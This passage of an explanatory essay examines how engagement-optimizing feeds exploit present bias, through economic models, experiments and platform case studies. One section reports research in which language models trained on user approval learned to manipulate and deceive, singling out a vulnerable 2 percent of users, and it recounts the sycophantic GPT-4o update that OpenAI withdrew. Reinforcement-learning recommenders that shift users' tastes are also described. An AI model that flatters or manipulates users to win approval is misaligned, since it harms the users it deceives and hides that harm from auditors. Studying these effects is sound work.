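| Current (q = 0.5, p = 0.6) | 3.50 | 2.50 |
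| Longer span (q = 0.55) | 3.72 | 2.94 |
| More moreish (p = 0.65) | 3.86 | 2.14 |

The platform keeps the more moreish feed, which is the worst of the three for the user. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a small rise in p lengthens the session at a rate of 1/(1 − p)², and a small rise in q at a rate of 1/(1 − q)². If the steps are the same size, the procedure therefore raises whichever number is already higher, which makes it even more likely to raise the same number next time. If the feed had started with q = 0.6 and p = 0.5, the same tests would have lengthened the span and helped the user.

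Three more rounds bring p to 0.8 and the user's utility to zero. Raising p again would drive the user away, so the platform accepts longer spans instead. After three rounds, q is 0.65 and utility has recovered to 1.71. But the user can now tolerate p = 0.85, which gives the longest sessions available, so the platform takes that step and utility falls to 0.05. The user benefits from better content only until the platform can raise p again.

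The assumption of equal steps is arbitrary, and on a real platform one kind of content may be much easier to find than the other. The Netflix improvements described earlier spread viewing over more titles, which looks more like a longer span than greater moreishness, though Netflix's records aren't enough to tell which it was.

### Finding each user's weak spot

Users differ in which content they find moreish. Suppose half of a platform's users find gossip clips very moreish (p = 0.8) and sports clips hardly moreish (p = 0.2), and the other half are the reverse. Everything else is as before. If the platform shows everyone an equal mixture of the two, p is 0.5 for each user, sessions last three items and utility is 3. A platform that learns each user's responses and maximizes session length will show each user the kind they find more moreish, which doubles sessions to six items and reduces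 utility to zero. The platform could instead use what it learned to show each user the less moreish kind, which would raise utility to 3.75 but shorten sessions to 2.25 items.

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users whose choices mix habit with planning. Their recommender earned a point when a user accepted a recommendation and lost one when the user refused. Users who found most content addictive usually ended up overusing the platform, those who found most of it non-addictive gradually left, and few settled into moderate use. Moderate use became more common when the researchers paired this recommender with a second module that lost points for long sessions. Because the researchers built the addictiveness into the simulation, it shows how one reward rule can lead users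 to two extremes, but not how many real people would end up at each.

Platforms can also exploit mistaken beliefs. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that sells a user one of several products at a time. Each product is good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and the user learns that a product is bad only by being disappointed. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning they don't disappoint anyone for a while. The paper's examples include mobile games that let new players win early. With enough data on how similar people behaved, the platform can tell which products are glossy, and users don't realize that it can.

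Suppose the user thinks each product has a 50 percent chance of being good, and that half of all bad products start out glossy. The platform can charge 0.50 at first, which is what the user thinks the product is worth. The longer the user goes without a disappointment, the more confident they become, and the price climbs towards 0.67. If the gloss never wears off, a glossy product never disappoints the user, so its price never falls. A product that isn't glossy has a one-in-three chance of being bad, and its price would fall to zero as soon as the user found out. The platform therefore earns more on average from the glossy product, even though it knows that product is worthless.

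If the gloss wears off quickly, the same knowledge helps the user, because the platform expects users to see through glossy products soon and steers them to others. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's data benefits users on average when gloss is short-lived and harms them when it lasts. When gloss lasts, a larger catalogue leaves users worse off if they start with similar beliefs about all the products. In the example, the chance that at least one product is glossy rises from 58 percent with three products to 94 percent with ten.

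The harm depends on users never understanding what the platform knows. If they did, they could treat an unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, and the platform's knowledge would be useless to it. The paper leaves open whether manipulation can last once people get used to such platforms. The users it models also aren't impulsive, although Makhdoumi says in Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* that platforms can predict the forces behind impulse buying and may use them for gain.

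In *Data Privacy and Temptation* (Liu, Sockin and Xiong, 2020), data sharing helps firms match people with ordinary goods more efficiently, but it also helps sellers of temptation goods find the weak-willed. The model assumes, as Gul and Pesendorfer's menu model does, that a weak-willed person loses whether they buy the tempting good or resist it, so the offer itself does harm. European and Californian privacy laws let people opt out of sharing data, but this may not protect the most tempted, because each person who shares makes those who don't less anonymous.

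There is less evidence from real platforms. The Douyin experiment described earlier suggests that personalization helps keep people on an app, but it can't show whether personalization does so by finding their weaknesses or their interests.

### Changing the user

The procedures described so far respond to users as they are now. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize its total reward over a long series of actions, so it can give up clicks today to get more later. Such a system can get more clicks by changing what the user likes.

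Suppose a left-leaning user clicks on 30 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of right-wing ones, and every right-wing post they see makes them 2 percentage points more likely to click on left-wing posts afterwards. Over ten posts, the recommender gets the most clicks by showing only left-wing ones, for an average of 3. Over thirty posts, it gets more clicks by starting with ten right-wing posts. The user then clicks on half of the twenty left-wing posts that follow, and the average total rises from 9 clicks to 11.

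Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found that a standard learning algorithm discovers this strategy by itself. They simulated five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and gave each 30 recommendations. The simulated users became more partisan after seeing the other side's posts, as studies of social media suggest can happen. The algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out the user's politics. It then showed mostly opposing posts in the second quarter and posts the user agreed with in the second half. With the centrist, whose tastes it couldn't shift, it mainly recommended centrist posts.

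Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, an algorithm exploits tampering if it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's preferences. Their simulation shows that an algorithm can find such an effect, but not that the effect is as strong in real users. A much cruder method, which showed random posts for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned about as many clicks as the algorithm. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the algorithm kept settling on tampering anyway. The similar number of clicks also suggests that, in this setting at least, a platform would lose few clicks by ruling tampering out.

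The most obvious thing a recommender can change about present-biased users is their habits. Allcott and colleagues' estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that an extra minute on social media leads to about one more minute in later weeks. A system that plans months ahead counts both minutes, so it gains nearly twice as much from recommending something habit-forming as a system that maximizes time in the current session.

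*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to plan ahead, and with a third penalized for shifting users' tastes. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected the feed to offer. Some tastes brought the recommender more engagement because users who held them chose more predictably. The study scored each recommender against users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

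| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender gave users the most value judged by their new tastes and none judged by their old ones. This is a problem for any welfare standard based on users' reflective judgement, because the recommender has changed the people doing the judging. Carroll and colleagues use the way tastes change under random recommendations as a rough stand-in for natural change and penalize large departures from it, without trying to say which changes are good. This is cautious, but it would also penalize a recommender for a beneficial change, such as teaching someone to love opera.

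The penalty cut engagement by about 30 percent, and a real platform would have to apply it without seeing anyone's tastes. When the researchers estimated tastes from simulated logs, they still ranked the recommenders correctly, but they overrated the manipulative one, scoring it at 1.28 by users' starting tastes when the true figure was −0.08.

Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which manipulation would benefit the recommender, and wrote in 2022 that its extent in practice "has yet to be measured". It also isn't clear how many platforms use reinforcement learning. Carroll's group credits work led by YouTube, Meta and others with significant gains in real-world performance, but *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes these methods as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. Avoiding reinforcement learning wouldn't remove the problem,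 since the short-sighted recommender moved tastes in the same direction, though less far.

### What creators learn to supply

Even a recommender that never changes can affect what creators make. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations by investing in quality, which users like, and in tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. Both raise engagement. The model also covers videos whose creators can increase either span or moreishness.

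Suppose a post is worth 1 + quality − tricks to the user, and its engagement is quality + tricks. Each unit of quality costs its creator 1, and tricks are free. Two creators compete for one user, whose attention is worth 1 to whichever creator wins it, and the user skips any post worth less than zero. If the platform ranks by engagement, both creators add tricks until their posts are only just worth viewing. After that, a creator can beat the other only by raising quality, which lets the creator add more tricks before the user skips the post. The post that the user sees has the following averages.

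| Ranking | Quality | Tricks | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Engagement ranking shows users posts of much higher quality than random ranking does, but it can leave them worse off. Immorlica and colleagues prove that it always does so if all users tolerate tricks equally and would get something out of a post made with no effort. If users differ in their tolerance, engagement ranking sometimes leaves them better off than random ranking. But it can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator aims at a narrow group of users and puts in little effort. A platform that cares only about engagement could therefore have a reason to rank by quality instead, if it could observe quality.

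The same model implies that if tricks take more effort, the average quality of what users see falls, because creators have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms should publish their ranking rules, as Twitter did in 2023, so that creators don't waste effort working them out. But users gain nothing in the example above, even though tricks there take no effort, so publishing the rules might raise quality without making anyone better off.

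Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks in a Twitter dataset with 1,730 participants, using the author's anger to measure tricks and the number of likes to measure quality. Angrier tweets did get more likes, but the correlation was weak: 0.13 in the personalized feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Likes are also a poor measure of quality because they are a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that anger attracts likes. De Pasquale and colleagues write that creators move towards sensational and emotionally charged formats because these are known to engage people. This is plausible, but the Twitter data are a single snapshot, so they can't show creators changing what they make.

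### Assistants trained on approval

Developers can also train chatbots on user reactions, such as a thumbs-up after a reply. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested this with simulated users and found that the language models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else appropriately.

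This is the same problem as in the gossip and sports example, but only a few users are vulnerable, so it is hard to see in the averages. If manipulation raises approval from 50 to 90 percent among the vulnerable 2 percent of users, overall approval rises by less than one percentage point. An auditor who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

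Thumbs-up ratings can favour replies that please immediately, because people give them before they know whether the advice was good, even though rating a reply takes more thought than letting the next video play. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Unlike the simulations, this happened in a deployed product, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. Users noticed the flattery quickly because the model flattered nearly everyone. They would have been much less likely to notice if it had flattered only the 2 percent most susceptible to it.

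## Why might competition fail to protect users?

Competition may fail to protect users because they can't always tell which platform is better for them, or leave one without losing touch with their friends. The usual argument, which *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) summarizes and then questions, is that platforms have to serve users well or lose them to rivals. This argument also assumes that platforms compete to attract users, but many earn their money from the time users spend after they arrive.

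### Competing for scarce time

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models free platforms that earn more the longer people stay. Each platform chooses its addictiveness, d. A higher d makes the platform less worth joining, but makes every extra minute more attractive to someone who has joined. The user sees each platform's addictiveness, decides which platforms to join, and then divides limited free time among them. Someone who knows that an app would hook them can therefore stay off it, but can't join and use it cautiously.

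If we measure time in minutes and utility in points, one of their examples makes a minutes on a platform worth

100 × (1 − e^(−(a − d)/100))

On a platform with d = 7, the first seven minutes only make up for the habit and bring the user back to zero. The user also loses half a point for each minute on the platform, because they could be doing something else.

| User's free time | Addictiveness, one platform | User's gain | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's gain |
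|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0 | 15.1 | 7 | 11.2 |
| 100 minutes | 31 | 0 | 16 | 7.2 |
| 200 minutes | 31 | 0 | 31 | 0 |

If there is only one platform, a user with 60 minutes to spare gives it all of them even if it isn't addictive, so the platform gains nothing by becoming addictive. Two non-addictive platforms would be better for the user, who would get 21.8 points. But each platform can take one minute from the other for every two minutes it adds to its addictiveness, d. Both raise d until the user would be equally happy using only one of them. Each still gets 30 minutes, but the user has lost almost half the gain.

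Competition helps when the user has 100 minutes. A single platform can stretch the user's visit from 69 minutes to 100 by becoming more addictive, and it keeps doing so until the user gains nothing from the visit. With two platforms, the user can drop the worse one and spend the time on the other, which limits how addictive either can become. In this example, competition hurts users who have less than about 81 minutes and helps those who have somewhat more. At 200 minutes it makes no difference, because the user has time to use both platforms fully and dropping one doesn't improve the other.

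The harm depends on people using several platforms at once. If each person could join only one, rivals would compete addictiveness down to zero.

The 60-minute result also assumes that when a single platform already has all of the user's time, and so earns the same at several levels of addictiveness, it chooses the level the user likes best. If it chose the worst, competition would always help users. Ichihashi and Kim address this by supposing that addictive features cost money to build, so a platform with nothing to gain from them leaves them out. If the features cost enough, competing platforms are more addictive than they would be under a single owner, however much free time users have. The competitors would then earn more if they all agreed to limit addictiveness, so the industry might have a selfish reason to regulate itself.

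The paper has no data on how scarce attention is. In the experiment described earlier, people paid to leave Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, which suggests that attention is quite scarce. But competition can also have better effects. Calvano and colleagues show that when a competitor turns to very addictive content, Instagram might respond by showing fewer ads, although its usage might also rise.

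### Caps and prices

Some governments have limited how long people can use a service. In 2003, for example, Thailand banned young people from online games between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a limit works by changing what platforms build. If there is only one platform, a cap of 69 minutes, the time the user would choose to spend on a harmless version, removes any reason for the platform to make its service addictive.

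With two platforms, a cap on total time can't bring addictiveness down to zero because the platforms still compete over how the user divides that time. In the example, the best total cap is about 55 minutes, which gives the user 11.3 points. A 69-minute cap on each platform would bring addictiveness to zero and give a user with plenty of time 30.7 points.

Users won't set such limits for themselves, even if everyone would benefit from them. One person's limit doesn't change how a platform designs its feed, so in the model it only takes away some time that person would have enjoyed.

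Charging a flat price also removes the reason to be addictive, because the platform earns the same however long people stay. But the price takes part of what users gain. If a user has 60 minutes to spend, two harmless subscription services would each charge 6.7 points and leave the user with 8.4, less than the 11.2 from two free, addictive services. Being able to drop one service and spend more time on the other protects the user. Extra minutes are worth more on an addictive service, so this protection is stronger when the services are free and addictive. A single subscription service would charge 15.1 and leave the user with nothing.

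### Customers who misjudge themselves

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, users know exactly how addictive each platform is. But naive users, who don't foresee their own lapses, will join platforms that sophisticated users would avoid.

DellaVigna and Malmendier worked out which contracts a firm should offer people who underestimate their self-control problems. Gym members expect to go more often than they will, so gyms do best by pricing visits below cost and making the money back through the membership fee. Credit card holders expect to borrow less than they will, so card companies make borrowing expensive. Both kinds of firm also delay fees and make it harder to switch, since customers underestimate how likely they are to renew. Contract and attendance records from three American health clubs cast doubt on the standard assumption that people predict their own use correctly and pick the best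 deal. A free feed resembles a credit card because it is easy to start using and harms users more the more they use it.

*Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) shows that competition doesn't remove contracts that exploit naive borrowers. Suppose a borrower gives later costs a weight of 0.70 but believes the weight is 0.72. A lender lets her repay either $100 next month or $140 the month after. She expects the delayed payment to feel like $100.80, so she plans to pay on time. When the month comes, it feels like $98, so she delays. Misjudging the weight by 0.02 costs her $40. Lenders compete for this profit by making loans look cheaper, which also leads her to borrow too much. Borrowers who predict their self-control correctly or underestimate it lose nothing.

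In the earlier session model, users' small errors in predicting their own behavior made little difference. Heidhues and Kőszegi's result suggests that such errors matter much more when a firm can design its offer around them. Heidhues and Kőszegi also find that banning large penalties for small delays can make borrowers better off overall. A feed has no penalty clause, but a platform that tests thousands of designs might find the ones whose pull users slightly underestimate.

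An honest firm often won't warn a rival's customers about hidden charges, because the warning may not win their business. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) illustrate this in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide. Hilton charges $80 and earns the other $20 from parking, phone calls and room service that guests didn't think about when they booked. A chain called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and tells everyone about Hilton's charges. The informed guests realize that they can stay at Hilton, bring a mobile phone and take taxis. If avoiding the extras costs them $10 in inconvenience, they pay $90 in effect, so they stay with Hilton. Transparent has paid for the campaign and gained no guests, a result Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing.

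### A kinder rival that naive users reject

The same thing could happen with feeds in the session model of Kleinberg and colleagues. As before, q = 0.5 and W = 1, so a user wants two videos on average. The kinder feed has p = 0.2 and videos worth 3 each. The moreish feed has p = 0.8. Its longer sessions contain more ads, and its company spends some of the extra revenue on slightly better videos, worth 3.2 each.

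| Feed | Gain a naive user expects | Actual gain | Session length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreish | 4.4 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Kinder | 4.0 | 3.75 | 2.25 |

Naive users don't expect to watch longer than they planned, so they compare platforms only by their videos, choose the moreish feed, and lose 3.35 a session as a result. If each video brings in one cent of advertising, the moreish platform earns 6 cents a session and the less moreish one earns 2.25 cents. The extra revenue from this mistake therefore pays for the better videos that attract users.

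Suppose the kinder platform tells everyone about the overruns. If the moreish app has a setting that pauses after every video, and the irritation of using it lowers users' payoff by 0.3 a session, informed users turn it on and gain 4.1. That is more than they would gain from the kinder feed, so they stay on the moreish app.

Without the pause setting, a user who foresaw more than about 11 percent of the overruns would choose the kinder feed. *Digital Addiction* found that participants foresaw about three quarters of their temptation. To attract someone with that much foresight, the moreish feed would need videos worth more than 4.4 each. Naivety alone therefore can't explain why such people stay on a bad platform, unless its content is much better.

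### When nobody wants to leave alone

Even people with perfect foresight may stay on a platform they wish didn't exist, because their friends are on it. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in the experiment with American college students mentioned earlier. They asked participants how much they would have to be paid to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and the answers determined whether some of them received a real offer of payment.

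| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user leaves | want $55 | want $47 |
| The user leaves, and the researchers ask other participants at the university to leave too | want $39 | want $37 |
| All participants at the university leave, including the user | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would rather have the platform switched off for everyone. Among students who didn't use the platforms, 83 percent would pay to have TikTok switched off and 56 percent would pay to have Instagram switched off. By contrast, 5 percent of participants would prefer a world without map apps.

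TikTok traps users because leaving alone is worse for them than staying. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off using it while others do. Being the only one to leave would make the user another $55 worse off, or $79 in total, so the user stays.

Present-biased users who wanted protection from their own impulses would pay to switch off their accounts whatever their friends did. On average, the students studied in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) wanted money to leave alone and would pay only if the others left as well. The paper points out that such a trap can arise even if everybody has perfect self-control and realistic expectations. Some students, however, said they stayed because of addiction rather than fear of missing out.

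The researchers studied only college students, who may worry more than older adults about being left out. Participants also couldn't be sure the shutdown would happen. In the Instagram survey, they put the chance at about 45 percent. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so the doubt probably made the trap look smaller than it is.

In such a market, a rival that treats users better can't win them over one at a time, even if they all recognize that it is better. Platforms can also gain users by making things worse for non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without accounts. They doubt that splitting the market among more platforms would necessarily help. Some of them have founded a company, Nomo, which works with retailers and other firms to get groups of people off social media together, and they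 accept that it may not catch on.

### Subscriptions and reputation

According to Ichihashi and Kim, subscriptions should work well, and they give Netflix as an example of a service that doesn't sell attention. Yet Netflix turns on autoplay by default, and autoplay made people watch more in the small experiment described earlier. Charging a flat fee doesn't seem to remove a company's incentive to lengthen viewing, perhaps because people who watch more are more likely to renew.

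Charging by use can be worse. Triviza (2024, *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*) finds that the most profitable contract for naive buyers of habit-forming goods is a "bargain then rip-off", with a fixed fee, a low price for initial use and a high price for further use. The short-drama app described earlier, whose paying viewers watched far more than they intended, also charges by use. Subscriptions are therefore most promising when the price doesn't depend on use.

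Reputation could protect even naive users. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, notes that colleges impose deadlines and attendance rules that most students dislike and that no college advertises. He argues that they can do this because people choose a college or an employer based on how others have fared there, without predicting their own behaviour. In his model, if people choose this way, competing firms will help naive workers overcome their present bias, even though the workers don't know why the firm suits them.

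Competing firms can help people with self-control only if people can't switch for a while after choosing. Employees can't change jobs the moment they get bored, but a user whose feed ends after 20 videos can immediately open another app. Laibson thinks self-control is hardest to support at home, where no firm enforces anything, and credits his spouse with making him turn off his phone.

Reputation also doesn't reflect harms that appear years later, and people may not think that others' experience applies to them. In an experiment by Fedyk that Laibson describes, participants gave later rewards a weight of 0.82, where 1 means no present bias. They estimated other people's weight at 0.87 and their own at 1.03, so they expected present bias in others but not in themselves. Firms also don't publish the most useful figures. Many gyms know from members' swipe cards how often the average member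 comes, but generally don't disclose it. Laibson's evidence that reputation protects people comes mostly from how colleges and employers operate, and nobody has shown that it protects users of feeds.

### Selling self-control and replacing the ranking

App stores sell tools that block distracting apps and websites, and a large enough market for these tools could offset the effects of the platforms' designs. But people who are fully naive about their present bias see no need for them, just as they see no need for screen-time limits. Laibson also says that participants in experiments often accept restrictions but rarely pay for them.

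Another possibility is middleware, in which companies other than the platform rank the feed. Users could then change the ranking without leaving their friends, which neither a subscription nor a blocking app lets them do. They would also choose the ranking in advance rather than while scrolling. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) studies the social network Bluesky, where outsiders build feeds that anyone can use. It warns that outsiders may not match the personalization that billions of people are used to, because they would have to build and run similar infrastructure. On Mastodon, another open network, users can filter their own feeds and servers can set policies, but outsiders can't supply shared rankings.

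Researchers have also re-ranked feeds on existing platforms from outside, often with browser extensions. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes one tool that lets users re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness, and another that shows them less partisan hostility. These tools show that outside ranking is technically possible, but not that naive users would choose a ranking that is better for them. A third party that earned money from viewing time would also have the same incentives as the platform.

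AI agents could compare options for users. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) reports experiments in which a user's agent asks several platforms for product recommendations. This gave more products a chance, but the agent's attention became the new bottleneck. Longer shortlists mostly added products that the agent ranked near the bottom, and barely changed which ones it ranked first or bought. Platforms also began to compete through their product descriptions. Checking those descriptions against past results helped direct the agent's attention to platforms whose claims had proved accurate.

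*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) models agents that keep a credibility record for each platform and update it after the user has tried the platform's recommendations. Such an agent could supply the reputation that Laibson's argument requires, as long as it learned how users felt afterwards about what they watched, not just how long they watched.

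## Does optimizing retention serve users' reflective interests?

A platform could also judge its feed by retention, meaning whether users keep returning over weeks or months. The hopeful argument for this is that people decide to return while they are away from the feed. During a session, the impulsive system can lead a user to watch the next video. Between sessions, users have a better chance of using the reflective system to decide whether another visit is worthwhile. If this is right, a platform that wants return visits would have to offer something users value on reflection.

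### Separating two reasons for coming back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) give the strongest version of this argument in *System-2 Recommenders*. They accept that people also return on impulse, and try to separate impulsive visits from deliberate ones.

Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with its aftershocks. Here the events are visits. A session of moreish content makes another visit more likely, but the effect vanishes quickly because people get bored. A session of valuable content has a longer-lasting effect. The rate of visits at time t is

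rate(t) = μ + Σ [a₁k₁e^(−k₁s) + a₂k₂e^(−k₂s)]

where μ is the rate at which the user would come anyway, and the sum runs over all past visits, each of which happened a time s ago. On average, a visit directly sets off a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through value. The numbers k₁ and k₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade, and the model assumes that k₁ is larger.

Suppose that μ = 0.3, k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 1, as in the paper's simulations, and that time is in weeks. The impulsive effect then halves in about 1.2 days and the reflective effect in about 5. On both a moreish feed (a₁ = 0.4, a₂ = 0.1) and a valuable one (a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 0.4), each visit directly leads to 0.5 more on average, so both settle at 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 visits a week. A platform that only counted visits couldn't tell the feeds apart. But 59 percent of the visits that a session directly sets off come within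 two days on the moreish feed, compared with 34 percent on the valuable one.

Even in this model, a high return rate isn't evidence of value. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could increase its daily users by making sessions so engaging that impulse alone keeps bringing people back. They propose estimating each user's reflective tastes from the timing of visits and ranking items by those tastes.

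Enough data would provably reveal both sets of tastes if three main conditions hold. The two effects must fade at different speeds. The sessions must be varied enough to show how the user responds to every feature of the content. And what the feed shows must not depend on when the user visited before, which is a difficult condition for a recommender that updates after every session. The records can only separate a fast effect from a slow one, so calling the fast effect "impulsive" relies on the assumption about k₁ and k₂.

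Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, with one simulated user, 1,000 items and ten features. The estimates of the user's tastes improved with more data, but were very inaccurate when the two effects faded at the same speed. Ranking by the estimated reflective tastes gave the user the highest value possible in the simulation. When the reflective and impulsive tastes were slightly opposed, ranking by their sum, which stood in for engagement, gave little more than half that value.

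The simulated user's behavior matches the model exactly, so these results don't show that real users return as the model predicts. The method also needs a great deal of data. The test of different fading speeds used 1,024 histories of 1,000 visits each, which would take one person 280 years to produce at ten visits a day. A platform would have to pool data from users who behave alike, as the paper suggests.

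### How much restraint retention provides

The session model of Kleinberg and colleagues is a fairer test of the hopeful argument, because its users return only after correctly judging that a visit is worthwhile. Suppose a platform has two users, both with v = 3 and q = 0.5. One has an outside option W of 1, and the other, who is busier, has a W of 1.5.

| Moreishness p | Session length | Users who visit | Total engagement | Gain if W = 1 | Gain if W = 1.5 |
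|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | stays away |

A platform that maximized only its visitors' average session would choose p = 0.8. One that maximized total engagement would stop at 2/3, because a higher p would drive away the busier user. Retention therefore restrains the platform. But at p = 2/3 the busier user gains nothing from visiting, and the other gains 2 of a possible 4. The number of users is the same at every p from 0 to 2/3, so keeping users gives the platform no reason to make the feed less moreish than it is at 2/3.

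The restraint also depends on how many users are close to leaving. If the platform had three users with W = 1 for each busier one, those four users would consume a total of 16 items at p = 2/3 and 18 at p = 0.8. A platform that maximized total time would therefore choose p = 0.8 and lose the busier users.

In another example, Kleinberg and colleagues set q = 0.5 and spread users' outside options evenly between 0.5 and 1. They also let the value of content rise with its moreishness, so that v = 1 + 0.7p. Their formulas give the following results.

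| Moreishness p | Share who visit | Average session of visitors | Items per person, including non-visitors | Average gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 100% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 92% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 62% | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 4% | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.00 |

Optimizing retention serves users well in this case. The best feed for users has p = 0.27, and a platform that made sessions as long as it could without losing anyone would choose a p of about 0.29. Some users are always close to leaving, so the platform loses them as soon as the extra moreishness outweighs the extra value.

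When sessions lengthen in an A/B test, visitor numbers can help a platform interpret the result. The content has probably improved if the number of visitors also rises, but the feed has probably become more moreish if people visit less often.

### Returning for other reasons

Real users may return to a feed that isn't worth their time, for at least five reasons.

Allcott and colleagues' payment experiment suggested that the effects of habit can last for weeks, and *System-2 Recommenders* would classify an effect that fades this slowly as value. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, in which a person's visits may have little to do with their experience on the platform.

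Platforms may influence a user's decision to return through notifications. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists, among the system's predictions, how likely someone is to open the Facebook app after receiving a notification. In the two-user example, the busier user stays away from a feed with p = 0.8. Suppose a notification appeals to their impulsive system and they open the app anyway. They lose 2.5 because they watch five items on average before the reflective system gets a chance to leave, but the platform still records that they came back.

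People also return out of social obligation, because their friends are there. A platform can therefore have high retention among people who wish it didn't exist, like many of the TikTok users in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment.

Suppose users foresee only three quarters of their overrun, in line with the estimate from *Digital Addiction*. The busier user then keeps visiting until p reaches 0.73, where they lose 1 on every visit. Raising p that far increases the platform's total engagement from 8 to 9.3, so the platform has a reason to do it.

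A user with few alternatives, represented by a W of 0.5, would keep returning until p reached 0.91. Retention therefore protects users least when they have little to do elsewhere. Retention can also rise without any improvement in the feed, for example because a rival app has closed or the weather has turned bad.

### What longer experiments found

Retention is an imperfect measure of users' interests, but it can reveal costs that a short test of engagement hides. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes an account by Meta's data scientists, describes an experiment in which some Facebook users received only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. These users visited Facebook less at first, so a test lasting a few weeks would have led the team to reject the change. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so it kept the experiment running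 for a year. Usage gradually recovered and ended up higher than with the usual number of notifications.

Platforms that count clicks can also misjudge what their notifications achieve. Meta (2022) found that when Instagram used predicted clicks to choose who got a daily digest, much of it went to people who were already active, many of whom would have seen the same stories anyway. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) adds that repetitive notifications can feel like spam over time and make people more likely to turn notifications off altogether.

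Google found a similar conflict between the short and the long run in search advertising. More ads bring in more money at first, but people who see poor ones learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. This learning is hard to measure because adding ads also changes clicks directly, and the direct effect is usually much larger. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains two ways to measure the learning despite this.

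- **Ending with identical treatment.** One group sees the changed ads for about three months while another sees the usual ones. Then both groups see the same ads. Any difference that remains must come from what people learned earlier.
- **Drawing a fresh sample each day.** Every day, the researchers also show the changed ads to a new random sample of people who normally see the usual ones. On that day, this sample and the long-term group see the same ads, so a difference in clicking reflects their different histories. This lets the researchers watch the learning as it happens.

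People's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google used these results to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that both users and the business benefited. The paper also describes a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measurements. The evidence for such models is thin because each three-month study provides only one data point, and changes to the page's design proved much harder to predict than changes to the ads.

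The ad and notification cases both show that a company can mistake a short-term gain for a lasting one. They are weaker evidence that retention can be used to detect temptation. Irrelevant ads and constant notifications annoy people, who gradually stop responding. A moreish video is pleasant to watch, and the harm comes later in lost sleep or undone work, which the user may not blame on the platform. A year-long experiment on moreish content might find that people gradually leave, or that they form a habit and visit more.

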